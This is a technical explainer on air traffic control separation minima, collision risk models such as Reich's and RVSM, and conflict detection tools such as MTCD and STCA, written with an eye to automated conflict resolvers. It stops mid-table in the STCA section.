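ADS-B has the best normal performance and the widest coverage, but the ground station does not measure the position itself. Jamming satellite signals can make positions disappear, and transmitting counterfeit ones (spoofing) can make an aircraft broadcast a plausible but false position. The same interference can disrupt the crew's navigation and affect many aircraft in the area at once. IFATCA reports that such interference was the one issue of note for controllers across ICAO's regions in one round of regional reports to the Air Navigation Commission. An independent check by radar or multilateration is therefore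 valuable even where ADS-B is more accurate.

Under Doc 4444, the surveillance minima generally apply only to aircraft that the controller has identified and can expect to keep identified. For ADS-B and multilateration, controllers measure the distance between the centres of the two position symbols on the display. With some radar symbols, they measure from the edges unless the authority permits otherwise. Whatever the minimum, two symbols may not touch or overlap unless the aircraft have vertical separation. Controllers cannot apply the surveillance minima between aircraft circling over the same holding point, and must separate them vertically instead.

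### How delay and error use up the distance

Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at the same level, each at 480 knots. They close at 960 knots, or 16 NM a minute, so a 5 NM gap between them closes in about 19 seconds. If an en-route radar updates every 12 seconds, they get 3.2 NM closer between updates. A display that showed only the last measured positions could still show 5 NM when the true distance was 1.8 NM. Most modern systems extrapolate positions between updates, which works well until one aircraft turns.

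Measurement error uses up more of the distance. At 150 NM from the antenna, a bearing error of 0.1° shifts an aircraft's displayed position sideways by about 0.26 NM. If the errors for A and B are in opposite directions, the displayed distance between them is wrong by about 0.5 NM.

The controller's response takes longer than the radar update. Assume that a new danger becomes visible after at most 12 seconds, the controller needs 10 seconds to notice it and choose a solution, the radio call and readback take 10 seconds, and the crew takes another 10 seconds to start the turn. By the time the turn begins, A and B are up to 11.2 NM closer than when the danger arose. If a busy radio channel delays the call by 15 seconds, they close another 4 NM. A controller who waited until a head-on pair was 5 NM apart would be far too late, because the minimum is the distance that must remain after the solution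 has worked.

The same delay hardly matters if B follows A along the same route and flies 20 knots faster, because B gains less than a quarter of a mile in 42 seconds. Doc 4444 therefore lists relative headings and speeds, workload, radio congestion and the limits of the surveillance system among the factors that controllers must consider when choosing a spacing that will protect the minimum.

ICAO's mathematicians calculate this response time with an Intervention and Timing Model. Perks explains that it covers every step from detecting a deviation to the aircraft's manoeuvre. Planners use the result in the collision risk calculations behind a separation minimum. They have applied the model mostly to oceanic airspace, and are adapting it to VHF radio and remotely piloted aircraft. A controller's message to a remote pilot usually travels to the aircraft and then over another link to the pilot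 on the ground. The pilot's command must travel back before the aircraft turns, so these delays also affect the separation needed.

The model can estimate how much a faster resolver would help. If software reduced the controller's 10 seconds to zero in the head-on example, the other steps would still take 32 seconds, during which the aircraft would close by 8.5 NM. Computing speed alone therefore justifies only a small reduction in separation distance. A larger reduction would need faster surveillance, a direct data link to the autopilot, or both, and each would need its own evidence.

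### Separation where VHF voice is missing

VHF radio travels roughly in a straight line, so a station at sea level can reach an aircraft at FL 350 up to about 230 NM away. Beyond that range, crews use long-range HF radio, which is often noisy, or exchange text messages by data link. ENAIRE (2026), the Spanish air traffic service provider, lists both methods for the oceanic airspace around the Canary Islands, where traffic passes between Europe and South America. The text messages there travel by VHF data link, satellite or HF.

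Before satellites could receive ADS-B signals, controllers could not continuously watch aircraft over most oceans. They relied on position reports and kept aircraft apart by time or large distances, which is called procedural separation. Better data links and more accurate navigation allowed minima of 30 NM laterally and 30 or 50 NM longitudinally. Since 10 November 2016, according to ICAO, controllers may apply certain reduced minima only when both aircraft in a pair meet specified standards of communication and surveillance performance, an approach called performance-based communication and surveillance. A poorly equipped aircraft can therefore increase the spacing for every pair it belongs to.

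Amendment 12 introduced the 15 NM minimum for aircraft without fixed tracks. In its *Update on the Amendment Concerning Separation Minima* (2025), ICAO expects the minimum to improve safety as well as efficiency. Fixed tracks make aircraft follow one another along identical paths, and the new minimum lets some of them leave those paths. Controllers should also find it easier to guide aircraft around storms with surveillance than with procedural separation. Introducing the minimum is optional. Service providers that do so may have to buy satellite data, upgrade their systems and train staff, but ICAO expects airlines to save more in fuel than they pay in higher charges.

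Two aircraft meeting head-on cover 15 NM in 56 seconds, while RCP 240 allows four minutes for one exchange of messages. Controllers therefore have to resolve such a conflict well before the aircraft are 15 NM apart, which requires reliable predictions of where both aircraft will go.

The 19 NM minimum shows more clearly how the conditions work together. Suppose two aircraft fly at 480 knots on parallel tracks 19 NM apart, and one mistakenly turns 10° towards the other. The turning aircraft drifts sideways at about 1.4 NM a minute. When it has drifted 3 NM, the normal limit for the alert, the system warns the controller. ICAO requires that, if the usual link fails, the controller be able to resolve the conflict by another means within nine minutes, including the four minutes that RCP 240 allows. In nine minutes the aircraft drifts another 12.5 NM, which leaves 3.5 NM between it and the other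 aircraft's track.

If the error were 15°, the aircraft would drift 18.6 NM in the nine minutes and could reach the other track before the controller had resolved the conflict. The separation distance is still acceptable because a large deviation, a failed link and another aircraft alongside at the same level rarely occur together.

For this reason, ICAO allows 15 NM instead of 19 NM between parallel or non-intersecting tracks if one of two conditions holds. The first is low traffic density, with an "occupancy" below 0.6. Occupancy is roughly the average number of aircraft close beside each aircraft on neighbouring tracks at the same level. The second is evidence that aircraft spend no more than 3 hours in every 100,000 flight hours at 7 NM or more from their cleared track, and no more than 1 hour at 11 NM or more. An airspace that qualifies could stop qualifying if traffic grew and deviations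 became more common.

The conditions can also increase a minimum. If the alert comes only after 4 NM of deviation instead of 3 NM, the lateral minimum between parallel or non-intersecting tracks rises by 1 NM, and by another 1 NM for each further mile of deviation. The distance in Doc 4444 therefore depends on surveillance, communication, navigation and the ability to intervene, and if one of these is weaker, another must be stronger or the distance must be larger.

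ICAO's panel is considering a similar exchange for parallel runways. According to Perks, it has proposed removing the requirement for a dedicated monitoring controller where the runway centrelines are at least 9,000 ft apart, provided that an automatic alert warns the approach controller of a deviation in time to act.

### The more detailed American rules

Doc 4444 allows 3 NM where the surveillance system's capabilities "so permit". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and operates US air traffic control, sets specific conditions for this. *Radar Separation*, part of its order to controllers, sets the minimum near airports at 3 NM for aircraft less than 40 NM from a single radar, and at 5 NM beyond that. With monopulse secondary radar, 3 NM is available out to 60 NM. The minimum depends on distance from the radar because a fixed error in bearing causes a larger position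 error farther away.

Some US facilities use a "fusion" display, which combines data from several sensors into one position for each aircraft. The separation minimum is normally 3 NM, but rises to 5 NM when the letters ISR, for "increased separation required", appear beside an aircraft. Two aircraft 4 NM apart can therefore lose separation because a sensor has degraded, without either changing course. If the display shows TRK instead, the controller has to establish separation that does not depend on radar.

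En route, the US separation minimum is 5 NM below FL 600 and 10 NM above. Controllers can use 3 NM up to FL 230, but only inside an area that local instructions define and the display can show. The sensor data must also be reliable, and aircraft must be close enough to the preferred radar or appear in a particular display mode. Near airports, a controller who doesn't know an aircraft's weight must leave 10 NM in front of it and 10 NM behind it, which is more than any wake minimum that would apply if the weight were known.

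Vertical separation depends on data in the same way. The FAA requires controllers who use this data to assign altitudes to monitor valid altitude reports. En route controllers may not use a reported altitude for separation if its symbol lags too far behind the aircraft's radar target, because a correct altitude shown in the wrong place does not prove that two aircraft are separated.

The FAA's approach suits software better than Doc 4444's general wording, because a program can read a sensor flag or calculate the distance to an antenna.

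### Larger distances in practice

Many control centres keep aircraft much further apart than Doc 4444 requires, particularly at transfer points, where one centre hands aircraft over to the next at a spacing the two have agreed. In 2024, an ICAO conference urged states to reduce longitudinal separation to 30 NM or less over oceans and remote areas, and to 10 NM or less elsewhere. ICAO's *Baseline Analysis of ATC Separation Standards Within APAC States* (2026) reports that only 341 of 1,229 transfer points in the Asia-Pacific region (27.7%) met the relevant target.

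Poor equipment does not explain most of the shortfall. The worst results came from points with surveillance on both sides, where only 48 of 657 met the 10 NM target. Controllers separated aircraft by time at 423 of all the points surveyed, including every one leading into Yangon's airspace. Cambodia, Fiji, New Zealand and the United States met the targets at every point where they accept traffic.

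An earlier survey found a similar pattern against an older and partly looser standard. CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers, cites ICAO's 2023 figure of 388 compliant transfer points out of 1,091 (36%). The two percentages do not show that practice has worsened, because the older standard's oceanic limit was 50 NM instead of 30 NM.

The distances inside each country's airspace are generally closer to the ICAO minima. ICAO's *Application of ATC Separation Minimums* (2021) found that several administrations, including China, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand, applied the recommended distances in airspace they managed, though it criticised one of Malaysia's two regions. Few states appeared to use 3 NM consistently around airports. The survey is incomplete because only 12 administrations had replied.

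Managers and controllers gave several reasons for the larger spacing. Some distrusted the arrival estimates from neighbouring centres. Others had only one surveillance system, had occasional communication problems, or wanted room for aircraft to climb and descend through the traffic. Some also believed that the ICAO minima needed an extra buffer to be safe. ICAO's regional office rejected this because the minima already contain buffers. It cited modelling from Singapore in which an arbitrary spacing such as 10 NM produced more conflicts and a higher workload.

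ICAO concluded that management decisions, rather than technology, caused the poor results. That fits the Bay of Bengal, where ICAO's *Application of ATC Separation Standards* (2020) reports that ADS-B had covered several major routes since 2015 without any reduction in aircraft spacing. But some of the reasons concern the surveillance and communication that separation minima depend on. A centre with one radar and unreliable communication cannot copy the distance used by a neighbour with two radars and reliable communication without first improving its equipment or showing that its controllers can handle a failure.

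Smaller distances also make a failure more serious. ICAO's *Project 30/10 Operational Perspectives on Network Capacity, Safety, and Human Performance* (2026) notes that controllers depend more on accurate surveillance, data exchange and automation as minima fall and traffic grows. For similar reasons, ICAO guidance says the spacing between routes must exceed the radar minimum. IFATCA's *ATS 3.8 Radar Monitoring* argues that IFATCA should keep its own policy on this, because ICAO can change guidance more easily than an Annex or Doc 4444.

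### What a resolver needs to know besides "5 NM"

A resolver that treats every aircraft as the centre of a circle with a 5 NM radius would apply the wrong rule in much of the world's airspace. It needs current information about at least the following:

| Input | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The authority's minimum for this airspace | The correct value may be 3 NM, 5 NM or an agreed 20 NM at a transfer point |
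| Source, age and quality of each position | A degraded sensor can raise the minimum immediately |
| Identification and valid altitude | Without them, the usual surveillance or vertical minimum may not apply |
| Communication link and its backup | A late instruction needs a longer conflict horizon |
| Approvals and equipment of both aircraft | One aircraft without RVSM approval needs 2,000 ft instead of 1,000 ft at FL 350 |
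| Wake category, landing order and wind | The wake minimum may exceed the surveillance minimum |
| Permitted manoeuvres | Some minima exclude certain solutions |
| Fallback separation | The aircraft must be able to reach it if the equipment fails |

Doc 4444 forbids vectoring when controllers apply the track-based minima of 14, 15, 17 or 19 NM. A resolver trained over land to solve conflicts by changing headings could keep every pair of aircraft more than 19 NM apart where these minima apply and still break the rules. The minima rely on aircraft following known tracks and on the system raising an alert when one leaves them. Doc 4444 does not forbid vectoring under the separate 15 NM minimum for airspace without fixed tracks.

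Developers also have to decide whether the resolver controls the displayed or the true distance between aircraft. The separation minimum applies to displayed positions, while collision risk depends on true positions. A simulator can provide perfect positions, but a real system receives old and slightly wrong ones. A resolver that always leaves exactly 5.0 NM between simulated aircraft will often fall below the minimum once wind, measurement error and slow crew responses are included. It needs a margin that grows with uncertainty, and its tests need realistic errors and delays, including errors that affect several aircraft at once.

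The spacing that controllers fall back on after a radar failure varies widely. ICAO describes a service provider that returned to 10 minutes, or 80 NM at 480 knots, which caused heavy workload and delays. ICAO suggested 20 NM instead, where VHF radio still works, crews can report accurate distances from a common point and controllers have the necessary training. On a 100 NM stretch of a route at one level, 5 NM spacing leaves room for 21 aircraft, 20 NM for six and 80 NM for two. Controllers with surveillance normally leave 20 to 30 NM between aircraft following one another, and keep the 5 NM minimum for crossings, climbs and descents. If the radar failed when a resolver had filled that stretch at 5 NM spacing, controllers would have to find other levels or routes for at least 15 aircraft.

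## How collision risk is calculated and when a separation minimum is acceptable

A separation minimum is acceptable if aircraft kept at that distance would collide rarely enough. For decades, planners judged this mainly from experience. ICAO's *Air Traffic Services Planning Manual* (1984) describes how they built a horizontal minimum from three parts: errors in the known positions, the time people need to communicate and react, and a buffer for air movements, aircraft size and an extra "miss" distance. ICAO warned that nobody had yet developed a universal system for calculating minima. It defended the vertical minima of the time by saying that experience had shown them to be adequate.

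The mathematics of collision risk grew out of a problem over the North Atlantic in the 1960s. Airlines wanted more tracks at the best flight levels, but experience was little help in judging separation distances that nobody had tried, and controllers had no radar to help them correct mistakes.

### Two methods of justification

ICAO's *Manual on Airspace Planning Methodology for the Determination of Separation Minima* (Doc 9689) describes two ways to assess whether a proposed system is safe. Planners can compare it with a reference system that authorities already consider safe, or calculate its collision risk and compare the result with a target level of safety.

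A comparison with a reference system is convincing only if the two systems are similar. In its simplest form, planners have to show four things:

1. The proposed minimum is no smaller than the one in the reference system.
2. Communication and surveillance are no worse.
3. Aircraft fly at the minimum distance no more often, and for no longer.
4. Navigation is no worse, including the rare large errors.

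ICAO's separation panel accepted ADS-B for 5 NM separation by comparing its position errors with those of a secondary radar that controllers already used for the same minimum. The panel did not need to know the absolute risk of collision, because factors common to both systems, such as the controller's reaction time, affected both equally. The weakness of this method is that any danger people have overlooked in the reference system carries over to the proposed one. Planners who want a smaller minimum also have to show that an improvement elsewhere makes up for it, which usually requires a calculation.

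The third condition is the easiest for a resolver to fail. Controllers normally leave far more than 5 NM between aircraft that follow one another. If a resolver often spaced them at exactly 5 NM, many more aircraft would fly at the minimum, and the resolver would fail the comparison with human control even though the minimum had not changed.

### The target of 5 accidents per billion flight hours

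The usual target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours applies separately to the loss of lateral, longitudinal and vertical separation en route, so planners allow 15 in all.

One collision counts as two accidents because the rate is based on the flight hours of individual aircraft. If 100 aircraft fly a million hours each and two of them collide, that is two fatal accidents in 100 million flight hours, or 20 accidents and 10 collisions per billion hours. The target of 5 accidents per billion hours in each dimension therefore allows 2.5 collisions. In a region with 20 million flight hours a year, that is one collision every 20 years per dimension. The method in the earlier example, with 1 collision in 10 million flight hours, has 40 times the allowed collision rate. The factor of 20 came from comparing collisions directly with the accident target.

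Planners arrived at such figures by projecting past accident rates forward. They assumed that flying would keep getting safer, gave mid-air collision a small share of the remaining risk, and divided that share among the dimensions. Each step involves a choice, and in the 1980s ICAO's panel obtained values from 1 to 10 accidents per billion hours for its study of vertical separation. It chose 2.5 for the part of the risk due to equipment. For the North Atlantic, ICAO had used a lateral target of 0.2 accidents in 10 million hours, or 20 per billion. The panel later recommended 5 per billion in each dimension for en-route systems introduced after 2000, a quarter of the North Atlantic figure.

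The target is therefore a policy decision based partly on calculation, and it covers only some collisions. ICAO's definition of collision risk, repeated in a 2022 paper for the Middle East's monitoring agency, counts only accidents "due to loss of planned separation". It excludes a collision between an airliner and a light aircraft in Class E airspace if no controller had planned to separate them.

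### The Reich model for parallel tracks

The British researcher P. G. Reich developed the best-known collision risk model in the 1960s. It applies to aircraft on parallel tracks where controllers cannot intervene quickly. The model treats each aircraft as a box as long, wide and high as the average aircraft. Two aircraft collide when their boxes overlap in all three dimensions at once.

For a typical aircraft, North Atlantic planners calculated occupancy as the average number of other aircraft at the same level on adjacent tracks within 120 NM ahead or behind, the distance flown in 15 minutes at 480 knots. If a neighbouring aircraft is equally likely to be anywhere in that stretch, the chance that it is alongside, with the boxes representing the two aircraft overlapping lengthwise, is the length of an aircraft divided by 120 NM.

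Aircraft on neighbouring tracks should be a full track spacing apart. For two of them to collide, one or both must stray far enough for the boxes that represent them to overlap sideways, and the boxes must also overlap in height. Multiplying the probabilities of these overlaps gives the share of flight time that an aircraft spends overlapping another.

To turn a share of time into a number of collisions, Reich divided by how long an overlap lasts. If two boxes 200 ft wide slide through each other sideways at 47 knots, they overlap for about 5 seconds. The faster they move, the shorter each overlap is, and the more separate overlaps it takes to fill the same share of time. The boxes can first touch end to end, side to side, or top to bottom, so the formula adds a term for each:

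N = Py(S) × Pz(0) × (λx / Sx) × { E₁ × [ΔV/2λx + ẏ/2λy + ż/2λz] + E₂ × [V/λx + ẏ/2λy + ż/2λz] }

N is the number of fatal accidents per flight hour from the loss of lateral separation. ICAO used these values for the North Atlantic:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Planned distance between tracks | 60 NM |
| Py(S) | Probability that aircraft on adjacent tracks overlap sideways | Depends on navigation errors |
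| Pz(0) | Probability that aircraft at the same level overlap in height | 0.25 |
| λx, λy | Average length and wingspan | 0.033 NM (200 ft) each |
| λz | Average height of an aircraft | 0.0085 NM (about 50 ft) |
| Sx | Distance ahead and behind in which neighbours count | 120 NM |
| E₁ | Occupancy, same direction | 0.5 |
| E₂ | Occupancy, opposite direction | 0.013 |
| ΔV | Average speed difference, same direction | 13 knots |
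| V | Average ground speed | 480 knots |
| ẏ | Average sideways speed between aircraft that have lost 60 NM of separation | 47 knots |
| ż | Average vertical speed between aircraft at the same level | 1 knot |

The formula calculates how often one aircraft collides with another. Adding up the results for all aircraft counts each collision twice, once for each aircraft involved, so the formula already gives the accident rate and its result does not need to be doubled.

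### A worked case

Suppose an invented fleet's navigation errors average 3 NM for 999 hours in every 1,000. In the remaining hour something has gone wrong, and the errors average 30 NM. In both groups, errors become exponentially rarer as they grow. ICAO's planners used a mixture of this form because most aircraft in their data stayed close to the track while a few strayed far from it.

Sideways overlap nearly always involves one aircraft close to its own track and another that has strayed by the full 60 NM. The calculation therefore needs the share of flight time, per nautical mile of width, that aircraft spend 60 NM off track on one side. Ordinary errors contribute almost nothing at that distance. The large errors contribute:

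0.001 × e^(−60/30) / (2 × 30) = 2.26 × 10⁻⁶ per NM

Either aircraft could stray, so the figure doubles. The boxes overlap sideways if their centres are within one wingspan of each other on either side, a band 0.066 NM wide. This gives Py(60) = 2 × 2.26 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.066, or about 3.0 × 10⁻⁷.

The bracket for traffic in the same direction is 197 + 712 + 59 = 968 per hour. For opposite traffic it is 14,545 + 712 + 59 = 15,316 per hour. Weighted by occupancy, they add up to 484 + 199 = 683. Then:

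N = 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.25 × (0.033 / 120) × 683 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

That is 14 accidents per billion flight hours, within the old North Atlantic target of 20 but nearly three times the modern target of 5. Opposite-direction aircraft make up only 2.5% of the neighbours but cause 29% of the risk, because they pass so fast. The rate is proportional to occupancy, so if traffic doubled with the same pattern, aircraft and tracks, it would rise to 28 accidents per billion hours.

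### Why the tail of the distribution decides the result

The rare large errors form the tail of the distribution. Changing the invented fleet's errors one at a time shows how much they matter:

| Navigation errors | Accidents per billion flight hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary errors only | 0.01 |
| Ordinary errors, plus large errors for 1 hour in 1,000 | 14 |
| Ordinary errors, plus large errors for 2 hours in 1,000 | 28 |
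| Ordinary errors halved, large errors still 1 hour in 1,000 | 14 |

An airline would reduce this risk by less than 1% if it bought equipment twice as accurate in normal use, but would halve it if its crews spent half as much time far off track. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a lateral minimum is safe.

ICAO's navigation requirements for the North Atlantic controlled collision risk by limiting large errors. Aircraft could spend no more than 53 hours in every 100,000 flight hours at 30 NM or more from their track, and no more than 13 hours in every 100,000 between 50 and 70 NM away. The 50 to 70 NM band surrounds the neighbouring track, where an aircraft can end up if its crew enters a wrong waypoint or misunderstands which track the controller has assigned. ICAO also required the standard deviation of the errors to be below 6.3 NM, but regarded this mainly as a guide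 for equipment designers.

Large errors are so rare that measuring their frequency takes a long time. The planners therefore avoided setting the permitted rate of errors at 60 NM so low that it would take too long to check whether aircraft met it. They also had to assume a mathematical shape for the distribution of these errors because too few could be observed, and two shapes can fit nearly all the data while giving very different risk estimates.

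The model also assumes that no pilot or controller acts when aircraft are about to collide, which ICAO considered cautious, and ignores the wake behind each aircraft, which ICAO considered slightly incautious. Its most important assumption is that aircraft enter neighbouring tracks at unrelated times. If aircraft at each level entered all the tracks together and flew at the same ground speed, they would stay side by side, and ICAO estimated that the true risk could be 3,500 times the calculated one. Scheduling software could produce this pattern without breaking any separation rule if it released aircraft onto the tracks at the same time.

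Most airspace does not consist of parallel tracks. For aircraft that follow one another or cross, ICAO uses models that the mathematician David Anderson began to develop in the 1990s, according to *Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories*. ICAO brought the models of Doc 9689 into one framework in its 2009 circular, *A Unified Framework for Collision Risk Modelling*.

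### The case of 1,000 ft at high levels

The reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM) is the clearest example of a distance that planners justified by calculation and then kept checking. It cut the spacing between flight levels from 2,000 ft to 1,000 ft, which increased the number of usable levels from FL 290 to FL 410 from seven to thirteen. The extra levels matter because long-range jets burn least fuel in a band only 4,000 to 6,000 ft deep. In 1984, ICAO considered the data on altimeters and height-keeping too limited to support the change. Several countries then measured how well aircraft held their levels, and ICAO's panel concluded in 1988 that 1,000 ft was feasible. Controllers began using it over the North Atlantic in 1997, in Europe in 2002 and in the United States in 2005. ICAO's *Manual on Implementation Vertical Separation* (2012) sets out the criteria that states and aircraft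 must meet.

The calculation resembles Reich's, with the dimensions exchanged. The aircraft are now on the same route by design, and the question is how often they lose 1,000 ft of height. ICAO's specification allows for each aircraft to pass 2.5 opposite-direction aircraft per hour at an adjacent level. It takes the probability of sideways overlap as 0.058 and limits the probability of vertical overlap to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸:

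2.5 × 0.058 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

This is the panel's target for technical risk, which comes from errors in altimeters and autopilots. The 0.058 probability of sideways overlap assumes that aircraft typically stray about 0.3 NM from the centre of the route. Satellite navigation has made aircraft far more accurate, which makes a vertical error more dangerous. If the typical sideways error fell to 0.06 NM, aircraft on the same route would overlap sideways about 28% of the time when they passed, and the risk would rise nearly fivefold, to about 12 per billion hours. Under the strategic lateral offset procedures in Doc 4444, crews in some airspace reduce this risk by deliberately flying up to 2 NM to the right of their track.

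A faulty altimeter is hard to detect in normal operation because the crew, the controller and TCAS all receive the same wrong altitude. Monitoring agencies therefore measure the aircraft's height independently, with ground receivers or satellite positioning, and use weather data to work out how high the assigned pressure level was at that moment. They estimate the altimeter's error from the difference.

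Regional agencies compare technical risk with the target of 2.5 per billion flight hours, then assess total vertical risk, usually against 5. Total risk also includes aircraft at the wrong level because of a misheard clearance, a bad handover between centres or a crew's mistake. *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM* (2005), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, lists the same two kinds of objective for Africa and the Indian Ocean. Planners there intended to introduce the minimum in September 2006 but did so two years later.

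The agencies have generally found technical risk within its target, but in some years estimates of total risk for the North Atlantic and for Africa have exceeded 5 per billion, mainly because aircraft flew at levels where controllers did not expect them. States kept the 1,000 ft minimum and tried to reduce the errors. ICAO had described a similar sequence for lateral separation in the North Atlantic, in which authorities would first deal with the operators responsible and increase the separation only if that failed. Once a minimum is in use, exceeding the target therefore tends to prompt corrective action rather than an immediate increase in separation.

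### Where the 5 and 3 NM radar minima came from

The original 5 and 3 NM radar minima appear to have been set without a comparable calculation. American controllers were using radar separation by the early 1950s, more than a decade before Reich published his model. Officials used operational judgement to choose round distances that suited the radars, displays and radio procedures of the time, and later relied also on the good record of those distances in use. Thompson (1997), in a study for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reviews how the US standards developed and the part collision risk analysis has played in setting and changing them.

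Later analysts mostly took the separation minima as given. *Required Surveillance Performance Accuracy to Support 3-Mile and 5-Mile Separation* (Thompson, 2006), for example, examines how accurate surveillance must be to support them. This is useful for approving a new sensor, but it cannot show that 5 NM was the right distance.

Brooker (2004), in *Radar Inaccuracies and Mid-Air Collision Risk*, asked a narrower question that can be answered mathematically: how large must a radar minimum be to make it extremely unlikely that aircraft which appear separated are about to collide because the radar is wrong? Authorities may then require a larger distance for operational reasons. In the second part of the study, Brooker argued that the existing safety target for en-route radar was too cautious and proposed 1 fatal accident per billion flight hours. This is lower than the general target of 5 per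 billion because it covers only one cause of collision.

As over the ocean, collision risk under radar depends mainly on rare faults, such as a false echo or a badly aligned antenna, rather than on ordinary measurement error. At 200 NM from the antenna, a typical bearing error of 0.1° shifts an aircraft's measured position by 0.35 NM, and the typical error in the distance between two aircraft is about 0.5 NM, a tenth of the 5 NM minimum. If errors follow a normal distribution, one large enough to make colliding aircraft appear 5 NM apart would essentially never occur. If large errors follow an exponential tail, the chance is about 1 in 3 million for each measurement.

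Most of the collision risk would remain even with a perfect radar. Most of a 5 NM minimum is there to give people time to notice and correct mistakes, and no one derived that part from a target level of safety. A developer who shows that a resolver keeps aircraft 5 NM apart has therefore shown that it follows a rule with a good record under human control, but not that the resulting collision rate is below 5 per billion flight hours.

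### Gross human error

Critics object that collision risk models describe aircraft that drift away from where they should be, whereas many collisions happen between aircraft flying accurately at a level or on a route that someone assigned or selected by mistake. An aircraft that accurately holds the wrong level adds nothing to the measured height-keeping errors.

In the vertical case, if two aircraft assigned to the same level overlap in height half the time, the technical allowance of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to an aircraft spending about two minutes in every million flight hours at a neighbouring level by mistake, with nobody intervening. One undetected ten-minute error would use up the allowance for five million flight hours.

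Modellers reply that they can include human error if they have data on it. The North Atlantic planners did so from the start. The tail of their error distribution included crews' blunders and misunderstandings with controllers as well as equipment faults. ICAO considered that an aircraft following a misunderstood clearance could be more dangerous than one with a navigation problem. Seven states were to send monthly reports of large errors, with their causes where known, to a central agency in Britain. The assessment of total vertical risk also includes human error.

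The reply is sound for airspace where errors can be detected and are reported, but weaker for a new system. ICAO warned that aircraft certified in one region would probably achieve the same ordinary accuracy in another, but that planners should not assume the same rate of gross errors. That rate depends on the layout of the tracks, the quality of communication and how people use the equipment. An automated resolver changes how people use the equipment and may add new gross errors, such as an instruction based on a false position. Planners cannot estimate the rate of these new errors from past data on controllers' mistakes.

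The models work least well in busy airspace near airports. Controllers there keep aircraft apart by constantly changing their paths, but Reich assumed that nobody intervenes. *Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories* points out that averages over a whole region also hide individual encounters, so analysts cannot use them to trace causes.

The number of infringements is an unreliable measure of collision risk. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026) notes that some encounters that comply with the minimum are dangerous, while some infringements carry little risk. Under a 5 NM minimum, two aircraft 4.9 NM apart and diverging have lost separation but are in no danger. Two aircraft 6 NM apart and closing head-on at 960 knots still comply, although they are about 22 seconds from meeting.

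### The duty to assess risk

Chapter 2 of Doc 4444 requires a safety risk assessment for significant changes to airspace, procedures or equipment. These include a reduced separation minimum, a new route structure, a new division of sectors, and new communication, surveillance or other safety-significant systems, or new functions of such systems. A resolver that issues instructions would belong in the last group, so it would need an assessment even if every separation minimum stayed the same.

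The assessors must consider all relevant factors, including aircraft types, traffic density, airspace complexity, communication delays and the capabilities of surveillance and alerting systems. After introducing the change, the authority must monitor whether the level of safety remains acceptable.

There is good reason to permit operational judgement where risk cannot be quantified. A redesigned sector or a new handover procedure may have no meaningful accident rate that anyone could calculate beforehand, and the radar minima themselves began as judgements. Those judgements came from controllers who understood the work and could recognise a bad arrangement. Experienced controllers can judge whether a learned resolver's individual solution looks sensible, but they have no comparable basis for judging how often the resolver will produce a dangerous one in a situation that neither they nor its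 developers have seen.

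## Conflict detection tools and short-term conflict alerts for controllers

Two kinds of ground-based software help controllers notice conflicts. Medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) uses flight plans to predict conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead, early enough for the controller to plan a solution. Short-term conflict alert (STCA) uses tracked positions to predict conflicts up to about two minutes ahead, and warns the controller of an actual or imminent loss of separation.

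EUROCONTROL (2017), in its guidelines on short-term conflict alert (STCA), distinguishes decision support tools, such as medium-term conflict detection (MTCD), from safety nets, such as STCA. Decision support tools can increase capacity and efficiency as well as safety, and may change how controllers work. Safety nets serve only to increase safety, so a control centre should ignore STCA when it calculates how many aircraft a sector can handle. European safety regulators likewise told centres not to rely on safety nets to provide separation, but let them include the nets' effect when calculating the level of safety achieved.

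### Medium-term conflict detection

An MTCD system predicts each flight's path from its planned route, its cleared levels and speeds, the forecast wind and a model of how that type of aircraft climbs and descends. It compares the paths and lists pairs of aircraft that may come closer than the separation minimum. With a 20-minute horizon, the conflict between airliners A and B could appear on the list when they were about 225 NM apart. A planning controller could then arrange a different level for B before it entered the sector. Many systems also let controllers test a clearance for conflicts before issuing it.

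Prediction errors grow with time. If the forecast wind along the route is wrong by 10 knots, the predicted position is wrong by 0.3 NM after two minutes and by 3.3 NM after 20. Errors in predicting climbs are often worse. An aircraft that climbs at 1,500 ft per minute instead of the expected 2,000 will be 5,000 ft below its predicted level after ten minutes.

A simple detector compares one predicted path per aircraft with the separation minimum, while a probabilistic detector calculates the chance that the distance will fall below it. Suppose the error in the predicted passing distance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 NM. Two aircraft at the same level that are predicted to pass 2 NM apart then have an 83% chance of coming within 5 NM of each other. For a pair predicted to pass 7 NM apart, the chance is still 25%. A tool that flagged only predicted distances below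 5 NM would miss the second pair, but flagging every pair like it would produce a false alert three times out of four. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.75 NM as the aircraft get closer, the chance for a pair still predicted to pass 7 NM apart falls to 0.4%.

MTCD's predictions also depend on what controllers enter. If a controller turns an aircraft by radio without entering the new heading, the system keeps predicting that the aircraft will follow its old route. Conformance monitoring, which compares an aircraft's movement with its expected path, can detect the difference. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.10-02a1 and PJ.10-02a2*, a specification from Europe's air traffic research programme, covers conformance monitoring as well as conflict detection and resolution.

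### How STCA decides to raise an alert

STCA can work without a planned route. A typical system repeats these steps every few seconds:

1. It takes each aircraft's position, level and velocity from the surveillance tracker. Most systems leave out aircraft that do not report their altitude, because such an aircraft could be in conflict with traffic at any level.
2. A coarse filter discards pairs that cannot come close to each other within about two minutes. This saves a lot of computing, since 300 aircraft make 44,850 pairs.
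3. For the remaining pairs, the system extends each aircraft's current motion in a straight line, both horizontally and vertically.
4. It calculates when the pair will be below a horizontal threshold and when it will be below a vertical one. If the two periods overlap, it records a "hit".
5. It raises an alert after enough hits, for example three in the last five cycles, if the predicted infringement is close enough in time. The repeated hits prevent a single bad position from setting off an alert. An imminent infringement bypasses these delays.

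Airliners A and B, level at FL 350 and crossing at right angles, show how the steps fit together. In this example, the coarse filter uses 8 NM and 120 seconds. The main test uses 4 NM and looks 100 seconds ahead, and the system waits until the aircraft are 70 seconds from the 4 NM threshold. With a four-second cycle, the times are approximately:

| Time before closest approach | Distance apart | Event |
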